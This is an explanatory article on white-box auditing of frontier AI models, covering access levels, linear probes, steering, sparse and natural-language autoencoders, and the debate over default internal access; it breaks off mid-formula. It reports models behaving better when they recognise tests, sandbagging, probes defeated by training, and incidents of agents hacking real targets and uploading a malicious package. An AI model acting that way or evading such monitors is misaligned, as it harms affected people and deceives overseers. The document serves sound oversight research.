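# White-box auditing of frontier AI models by governments and independent auditors

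## What auditors can see inside a model, and how they read it

White-box auditing means judging an artificial intelligence model by its internal computations as well as by what it writes and does. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Before release, developers test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion, and for misalignment, a tendency to act in ways the developer did not intend. Most of these tests examine how the model behaves when given a task. But developers can also record every intermediate number a language model computes, and researchers have built tools that extract information from those numbers. Developers already use these tools before some releases, while governments and independent auditors have mostly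 had to work without them.

Definitions of "audit" vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any structured evaluation that looks for risks by checking a model against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as an outside party verifying the developer's own safety and security claims with deep and secure access to non-public information. Most current work falls well short of that. According to the 2026 paper, outside assessors rely mainly on public information and public products, and developers who grant further access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

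### An ordinary evaluation before release

The developer does most of the testing and publishes the results in a report called a system card when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has about 210 pages on capabilities, misuse, honesty and other topics. A few of those pages cover white-box analyses of the model's internals. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers received a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. They want the version without it because a refusal hides what the model could have done.

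An evaluation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is a fair example of the position outside auditors are in. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which sends text to a model on the developer's servers and returns the model's output. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version of it without safeguards, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts) and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list of what METR received includes nothing from the model's internal computations. METR ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It then published a short post with the estimate, its uncertainty and a judgement on whether the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold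 for AI that improves itself. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post.

Outside testers seldom have much time with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The list is a rough guide to the industry, because an AI model compiled it, miclchen only spot-checked it, and many evaluations disclose no duration.

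Even a tester with plenty of time can be misled by a model's behaviour in two ways. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Sandbagging, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as strategic underperformance in evaluations, can make a model look less capable than it is. In both cases the output is the same as a safe or weak model would produce, so a tester might want other evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four places to look: the model's external actions, its chain of thought, the messages that AI agents send one another, and the internal activations.

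### Four kinds of access

Evaluators can examine only what the developer allows. With black-box access, they can just send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run sets of test questions and to try to get around the safeguards with hand-written prompts.

Grey-box access may add the raw reasoning text, limited fine-tuning (further training of the model), or log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Log-probabilities show how close the model came to picking a different word, which a single answer doesn't show, so an evaluator needs fewer repeated runs to measure a tendency.

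White-box access lets an evaluator examine, and sometimes alter, the model's activations, weights and architecture. The evaluator can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in one number would change the result, and use them to search for harmful prompts far more efficiently than by trial and error. All of this is possible under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator runs whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

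Outside-the-box access, a term Casper and colleagues introduced, is access to what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documents, internal test results and staff. It lets an auditor trace a problem back to a decision someone made, which testing the finished model cannot do. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works temporarily inside the developer, may get some of this access, along with access to internal systems.

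Authors define these categories differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access. Raw reasoning text is grey-box in the usage above, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as black-box. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an auditor "had grey-box access" unless it comes with a list of what the auditor received.

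Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies what model access, information about the model, and time auditors get, and each higher level includes everything in the one below. The levels follow the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can do with it |
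|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to earlier snapshots and versions without harmlessness training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Broad topics in the training data; system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control of how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Tool configurations; detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Draw out capabilities that plain prompting misses; stress-test the safeguards |
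| AL3 | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator sets; the safety filters themselves | Contents of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Read and alter the internals, look there for sandbagging, check the developer's reported results |

Most of the evaluations in miclchen's list fall short of AL1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues mention limited views of activations under grey-box access, but AL2 does not include them. In practice, an evaluator who wants to use the tools below on a closed model needs part of AL3.

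Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples and so changing its weights, is hard to place in these schemes. An evaluator might train a model on a few hundred answered questions about pathogens to see whether it then reveals knowledge it normally withholds. Casper and colleagues class this as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning at AL2. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give it its own category, apart from sampling the model's outputs, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining background information. Theirs is the clearest treatment, because fine-tuning changes the model instead of reading it, and an evaluator can do it through an API without seeing any activations. Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the most the model could do, but the result comes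 from a slightly different model and doesn't show whether the original was hiding the ability or lacked practice.

### Activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "computation" may split into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final numbers to compute a score for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

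Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Training fixes the model's weights, also known as parameters, which stay the same whatever the user types. The model computes new activations for every token of every input, so they carry information about what it is computing at that moment. One token at one layer typically has thousands of activations, and a person can't interpret them by reading the list.

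Such a list can be pictured as a point in space, with one axis per number. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all rest on the working assumption that models tend to represent a property as a direction in this space. If there is a direction for "this text is in French", the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect labelled examples, say a thousand passages in which a model deceives someone and a thousand in which it is honest. They run the model on each passage and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two groups. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts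 and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) built probes this way for harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews, and held back a fifth of each dataset for testing.

The finished probe is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's list of learned weightings (separate from the model's weights) and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three entries, h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), and the probe had learned w = (1, 2, 1) and b = −1. The products are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.5, which add up to 1.9. Adding b gives 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71.

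The score measures how much more the activation resembles those from examples a person labelled "deceptive" than those from examples labelled "honest". It does not measure intent, so it does not mean there is a 71% chance that the model is deceiving someone. If the deceptive examples all came from role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play. It may also respond to text that merely discusses lying. A low score does not prove honesty, because the model may represent a new kind of deception in a way that the examples did not cover.

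A probe can run during ordinary use with almost no extra computation, because it uses activations the model already computes. However, whoever builds the probe must know in advance what to look for and have examples of it.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The evaluator picks a direction v, for instance the average difference between activations on deceptive and on honest passages. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the model continues its computation from there. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the evaluator stops adding αv.

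In the example above, an evaluator could steer the model by subtracting half of w from h. The activation becomes (0.3, −1.2, 1.0), the sum falls from 0.9 to −2.1, and the probe's score drops from 0.71 to about 0.11. This drop follows from the algebra alone, so it is not evidence about the model. But if the model's answers change too, the evaluator has some evidence that the direction helps produce them, which a probe score cannot provide. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test can look for a direction that tracks this recognition, subtract it, and run the test again.

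The evidence is limited because a strong push can move the activations into regions the model never reaches by itself, and a change in behaviour may then reflect damage.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe or a steering direction answers a question that somebody has already thought to ask. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list what is in an activation without being told what to look for. Single entries of an activation do not serve this purpose, because each tends to take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a dictionary of directions, much larger than the number of entries, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

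h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is the amount of that direction present. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum close to the original activation while keeping almost all the amounts at zero. The autoencoder that Tillman and Mossing trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 512,000 directions, of which 64 are active for a typical token.

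Training produces directions without labels. To label one, a person or another AI model collects the texts in which the direction is most active and looks for what they have in common. If they all contain legal threats, the direction is labelled "legal threats". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) identifies labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable, because a label that fits one body of text may not fit another. The dictionary may also lack a direction for the property an auditor cares about. Once a direction has a label, an auditor can use it in a probe or for steering.

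### Tools that turn activations into text

Activation-to-text tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without using the dictionary. Activation oracles, one family of these tools, are language models that take an activation and answer a question about it. Developers train them on cases where the right answer is known, for instance because it was in the target model's instructions, so the training covers only what researchers can already check.

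Natural language autoencoders do not need an answer key. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with an activation inserted in place of a word, and writes a description of that activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close match, while also teaching the reconstructor to use them better. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it recovers each activation perfectly.

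An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text that led up to each activation. The finished tool can also supply steering directions. In one demonstration, the target model is about to complete a rhyme, and the description mentions a rabbit. The researchers change "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the two outputs as the direction to add to the target model's activations.

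Because the descriptions are easy to read, auditors may trust them too much. The training objective doesn't require them to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that it rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, and a description can do that without being accurate. The tools do invent details that the original text never contained. An auditor can catch an invented phrase by checking the text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore advises reading for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing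 (2026) have extended the design to draw on several layers and positions at once, handle long transcripts and make fewer false claims.

### How researchers test the tools

Tools that give a score, such as probes, are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive passage higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two deceptive passages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC does not depend on the score chosen to trigger an alarm, an auditor cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect in use. Where honest passages vastly outnumber deceptive ones, a detector with a high AUROC can still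 raise mostly false alarms.

AUROC also requires labels, and nobody has a reliable set of labels for hidden flaws in real frontier models. Researchers therefore make their own test cases. They deliberately train a model to have a known flaw and call it a model organism, a term from biology. In an auditing game, one team plants such a flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic has used a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Anthropic counts the game as won only if the auditor, which may be an AI agent, names that motivation. The organisers can compare tools on the same flaw by changing which ones the auditor has, and they can also vary whether it sees the training data. A deliberately planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than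 one that arises by accident in ordinary training, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

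## The case for making internal access a default

The argument for giving outside auditors white-box access began as a general criticism of output testing. Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had used black-box access and a little documentation. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, has since made the argument more specific, and its supporters now ask for particular kinds of access by default.

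### What output testing misses

Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries can show that a model has failures but cannot, without further assumptions, show that it has none. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour.

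Black-box testing has other weaknesses, according to the paper. An auditor who sees only a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The choice of test questions biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. The model's own explanations are little help because they often don't match how it reached its answer. When a test does find a problem, the main remedy it offers is to train on the failed examples, which may not fix the cause. The paper cites experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

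White-box access can help auditors find attacks and test a model's worst-case behavior. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. An auditor with gradients for the closed model could run the search on it directly. Auditors can also alter the model's activations to put it in a bad state without first finding a prompt that does so. If the model still behaves well, they have more evidence about its worst-case behavior, though the experiments that best support this inference used image models.

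More importantly, internal access could provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular failure. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who sees only outputs can just collect conversations and look for pandering, but one who also sees activations can train a classifier to tell which politics the user has stated. If no classifier can do this, the model has nothing to base the pandering on, which is better evidence than a large number of balanced answers. Such evidence will be hard to get, however, because a capable model will nearly always represent something the user has just said. The classifier will therefore usually succeed, and its success doesn't show that the model panders.

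Outside-the-box access gives auditors information about how a model was built and tested. Researchers who searched popular training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor can learn from internal test results what the developer has already checked, and can get help from the developer's engineers. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

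*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reaches more modest conclusions than its title suggests: auditors should disclose what access they had, and anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access. Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient", and they concede that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works inside. They raised the issue early because they feared that black-box audits would become the norm. A weak audit can also do harm by persuading regulators to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception and whose staff co-wrote the paper, described the aim in its own summary as knowing that a model "does the right thing for the right reason".

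### The argument from evaluation awareness

Collecting more outputs gives an auditor a fuller sample of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts from this problem. Apollo wrote the policy post with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

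The post concerns loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models can recognise tests.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.
3. Some of this recognition never appears in the chain of thought.
4. An evaluator who has only outputs, or outputs and written reasoning, therefore can't tell a safe model from one that behaves safely when tested.
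5. So outside evaluators need access to the internals before they can make or verify strong claims about loss of control.

In their post, Apollo Research and AVERI cite system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that report models speculating in writing that they were being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that such remarks became far more common over a single training run. The post also cites an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI that tested whether this recognition affects o3's behaviour. When the researchers removed reasoning about evaluation from the chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The post also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes and an activation-to-text tool detected more recognition than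 the model expressed in writing.

The o3 experiment is good evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but the researchers only had to edit the model's written reasoning, which is grey-box access. Only the claim about unwritten recognition depends on access to activations.

Few researchers dispute that evaluation awareness is a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as settled that such awareness has confounded some existing evaluations. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Researchers agree less on the remedy. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppressing the awareness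 alongside two measures that don't require the evaluator to have internal access: making tests resemble real use, and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training.

The evidence shows that a model's awareness of being tested sometimes affects black-box results. Apollo Research and AVERI go further than their evidence when they write that evaluators must assume this awareness is always present and materially affects every result. That assumption makes sense as a precaution in tests of deception, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the transcript can't rule recognition out. It makes less sense for a positive finding about capability, because a model that writes working attack code in a test has shown that it can write such code, whether or not it recognised the test.

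The argument depends most on a further premise, that activations are more reliable evidence than outputs. Apollo Research and AVERI hold that safety training can stop a model from expressing a misaligned goal without removing the goal's internal representation, so that activations provide a signal "harder to suppress through training than surface outputs". This is plausible, because developers mostly train on what a model writes and does, which affects activations only indirectly. But the post doesn't measure how much harder suppression is, and the advantage would shrink if developers began to train against the readings of internal tools. Auditors must also be able to read the signal with the tools they have, and only experiments can show whether they can. If those tools miss recognition that a model doesn't put in writing, or report it where there is none, full access helps an auditor little.

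### Three demands

Apollo Research and AVERI first ask for a minimum standard under which outside evaluators receive the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. This covers much of AL1 and AL2 in the access levels set out earlier, plus the activations from AL3. Elsewhere in the post, they make default access to activations conditional on evaluators having reasonable grounds to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Since they also want evaluators to assume evaluation awareness everywhere, this condition will always be met.

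They also ask for steerable endpoints, API connections through which an evaluator could use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this internally with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The developer could supply the steering direction and keep the activations to itself, so this exposes less than the minimum standard does. But the evaluator then relies on the developer's choice of direction. If that direction tracks test recognition poorly, suppressing it will change little, and the model will seem to behave the same whether or not it recognises a test. They ask this only of developers that already use such steering in their safety tests.

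Their remaining demand is that outside evaluators receive access functionally equivalent to any kind the developer's own evaluations relied on. A developer is exempt if it demonstrates that the access is unnecessary, or that alternatives give evaluators an equivalent ability to run state-of-the-art evaluations for loss of control.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" allows a developer to keep the weights on its own servers and offer an interface. The exception puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas evaluators currently get only the access they can negotiate. The part about alternatives is fairly strict, because an evaluator must be able to *run* evaluations, so a written summary of the developer's own results would not qualify. "Unnecessary" is much looser, because the post doesn't specify who decides. If developers judge their own demonstrations, they could routinely exempt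 themselves from giving access.

Parity also depends on what the developer does. A company that never examines its model's internals would owe outsiders no internal access under this demand, and one that does could call the work research and leave it out of its evaluations. The minimum standard avoids this problem because it includes activations whatever the developer does. Equal access wouldn't give outsiders equal ability, either. For example, an auditor who receives only activations can't build a natural language autoencoder, because that requires copies of the model itself. Unless the "relevant tools" in the minimum standard include tools like this, outsiders would be limited to probes and whatever else they can train themselves.

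Apollo would be among the evaluators to receive this access. Its staff also helped write the 2024 paper and AVERI's longer proposal of January 2026, so the three documents are best read as a single argument developed over time.

### How much assurance each level of access can support

In that January proposal, Brundage and colleagues start from distrust of the company, whereas the May post starts from distrust of the model. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lowest level, the auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. At the highest, the conclusion should hold even if the developer actively tries to deceive the auditor.

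| Level | Duration | Access to the model | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and log-probabilities | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
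| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
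| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the later dates assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so their near-term plan does not include full white-box access. Four months later, AVERI asked for access to activations as part of a minimum. The two positions are compatible if an auditor can study one model's activations without the rest of AAL-3, which also gives auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision in the company. The January paper partly allows this, because its AAL-2 auditors already use model internals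 to investigate sandbagging.

Even with internal access, an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company, because the developer may be using a riskier model internally or may change the safeguards the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models.

### Who would use internal evidence, and for what

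Developers have the least need for outsiders to provide internal evidence, since they can already examine their own models. When they decide whether to release a model, this evidence can help them tell a blunder from a knowing violation. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Teaching a model that such actions are forbidden is unlikely to be enough if it already knows this. A check before release can still come too early to catch some problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic held before wider internal use of that model. The most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review,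 in monitored use.

Government testers have to decide whether to warn a developer or their own government about a model, how far to trust a clean result, and how to interpret a bad one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions and says the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A probe of the model's internals for test recognition, run at each step, would have given them some evidence. If the agent represented its targets as simulated, isolating the test better might be enough. If it represented them as real people, the same behaviour could occur in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute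 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts the US government's testing centre, CAISI, among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

A regulator has the narrower job of checking whether a developer has met its obligations. Suppose the developer argues that its model is safe, partly on the evidence that suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested made little difference to its behaviour. That result depends on which direction the developer suppressed and how strongly. Without internal access, a regulator or its auditor could not vary both to check whether the result holds, and would have to take it on trust.

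Public buyers, such as a health service or a defence ministry, are unlikely to examine activations themselves. They would rely on an audit report when deciding whether to buy a system and what to use it for. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits part of procurement, with stricter requirements for high-stakes uses. Internal evidence could add to the report some reason to expect that the model will behave in a hospital as it did in testing. Insurers and investors could use the same report to price the risk.

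Incident investigators have to work out why something went wrong. In one case Anthropic has described in detail, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public code repository, during a cybersecurity exercise, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been falsely told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had examined the 234 actions at which the model explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), a natural language autoencoder produced a description indicating that the environment was real.

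Anthropic considers its internal evidence inconclusive on its own. Stronger evidence came from experiments that don't require access to activations. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. In this case, the internal readings supported a conclusion that the investigators could largely have reached without them.

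METR is to investigate the same incident and three others independently, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR's access covers transcripts and conversations with staff, but does not mention activations. The parity demand would not clearly fill that gap, because its wording covers a developer's evaluations but not its investigations after an incident.

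## The cases for waiting, for other evidence, and for limiting access

METR may need only transcripts and conversations with staff for that investigation. People who doubt that auditors should get activations by default often make a similar point about audits in general, but their reasons differ. Some think the tools aren't good enough yet. Others think an auditor would learn more by spending the same effort elsewhere, however good the tools are. Developers mostly worry about what outsiders could take away.

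### Waiting for better tools

The best evidence for waiting comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that uses the tools itself. In its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked how well people can oversee AI systems and how long that will last. They interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They covered the four places where AISI looks for evidence, as well as how future models might store memories and whether developers could train models to be honest. They found more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and rated the likelihood and severity of each. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings don't cover systems far more capable than people.

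Taylor, the lead author, summarised the findings on the forum LessWrong, writing that chain of thought is currently the most informative source, though it is under pressure. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight. White-box methods are "a promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to compensate if the other sources get worse. Developers have started to use linear probes in some products, while more advanced tools remain experimental.

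Taylor also said, as a personal view, that evaluators today can usually find a hidden goal the model is aware of, but that flaws it isn't aware of, such as isolated backdoors, are usually much harder to catch. Evaluators can find these hidden goals either with white-box tools or with a prefill attack, in which they write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. If Taylor is right, white-box tools work well where a simpler method might also work, but are less reliable in the harder cases.

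The tools also depend on models representing things in a way people can interpret, which AISI counts among the properties that may not last. Models can lose this property through representational drift. As training continues, the direction that marks a concept can move, so that a probe built for an earlier version measures the wrong direction. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers trained an open Mistral model partly against a probe for harmful answers, so that training could change the activations the probe scored. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, well below chance. Moving the old probe to another layer wouldn't have solved the problem, because the damage began around layer 6, well before layer 19, where the probe was. But new probes fitted to the changed model reached 0.83 to 0.87.

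Drift did not always damage the probe this much. The average difference between activations on harmful and safe answers rotated under every kind of training the researchers tried, but the original probe deteriorated mainly when training could act on the activations through the probe. An auditor whose old probe stops working can therefore still monitor the model if they can get fresh activations and labelled examples. Labels are easy to get for harmful answers but much harder for hidden motives.

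Anthropic's researchers have also lowered their ambitions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team long aimed to break models' internals into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

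Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong with the older programme. Methods that worked on tiny models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A direction labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. In practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well as the maps.

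Neither AISI nor Anthropic concludes from this that auditors should be denied white-box access. But someone who wants to wait could argue that if a regulator required white-box analysis in every audit next year, auditors would report that their probes had found no sign of deception, and officials and buyers would trust that result too much. Casper and colleagues feared the same effect from black-box audits. A developer whose release depended on the result would also have a reason to train the model until the probes found nothing, and the Mistral experiment shows that such training can undermine a probe.

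A rule written now might also specify the wrong tools. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most individual neurons in large models have one main function, which contradicts the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. Some OpenAI staff called the result historic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considered it an important advance but not a sign that researchers would soon solve interpretability.

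Supporters of default access can accept nearly all of this evidence. A tool may be too unreliable to show that a model is safe and still be good enough to help an auditor decide where to look. If an activation-to-text tool describes a model as planning to hide a file, the auditor can search the transcripts for that file. A wrong lead wastes some time, but the tool becomes dangerous only if the auditor treats the absence of leads as proof of safety.

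Waiting has its own risks, because the other evidence is getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a follow-up to the May report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that oversight relies on in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve and deploy white-box monitoring sooner, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. White-box tools also aren't alone in being immature. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers poorly understand their limits.

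Drift is also a reason to start early, because an auditor needs activations from before and after training to measure whether a concept has moved. Taylor lists this measurement among the most useful research outsiders could do. Developers might also train models to pass audits, so Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training to serve as an independent check. An auditor could do this by building probes the developer never sees.

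This reply gives good reason to let auditors study activations now, but much less reason to make a model's release depend on what they find.

### Spending the effort elsewhere

An audit has limited time, staff and computing power, and a developer will agree to only so many requests. Studying activations is therefore justified only if it is more useful than whatever the auditor gives up to do it. This is the substitution argument, and it could succeed even if the tools worked well.

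More runs of the model are the simplest substitute. Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion p of runs. An auditor who does n independent runs will see the misbehaviour at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

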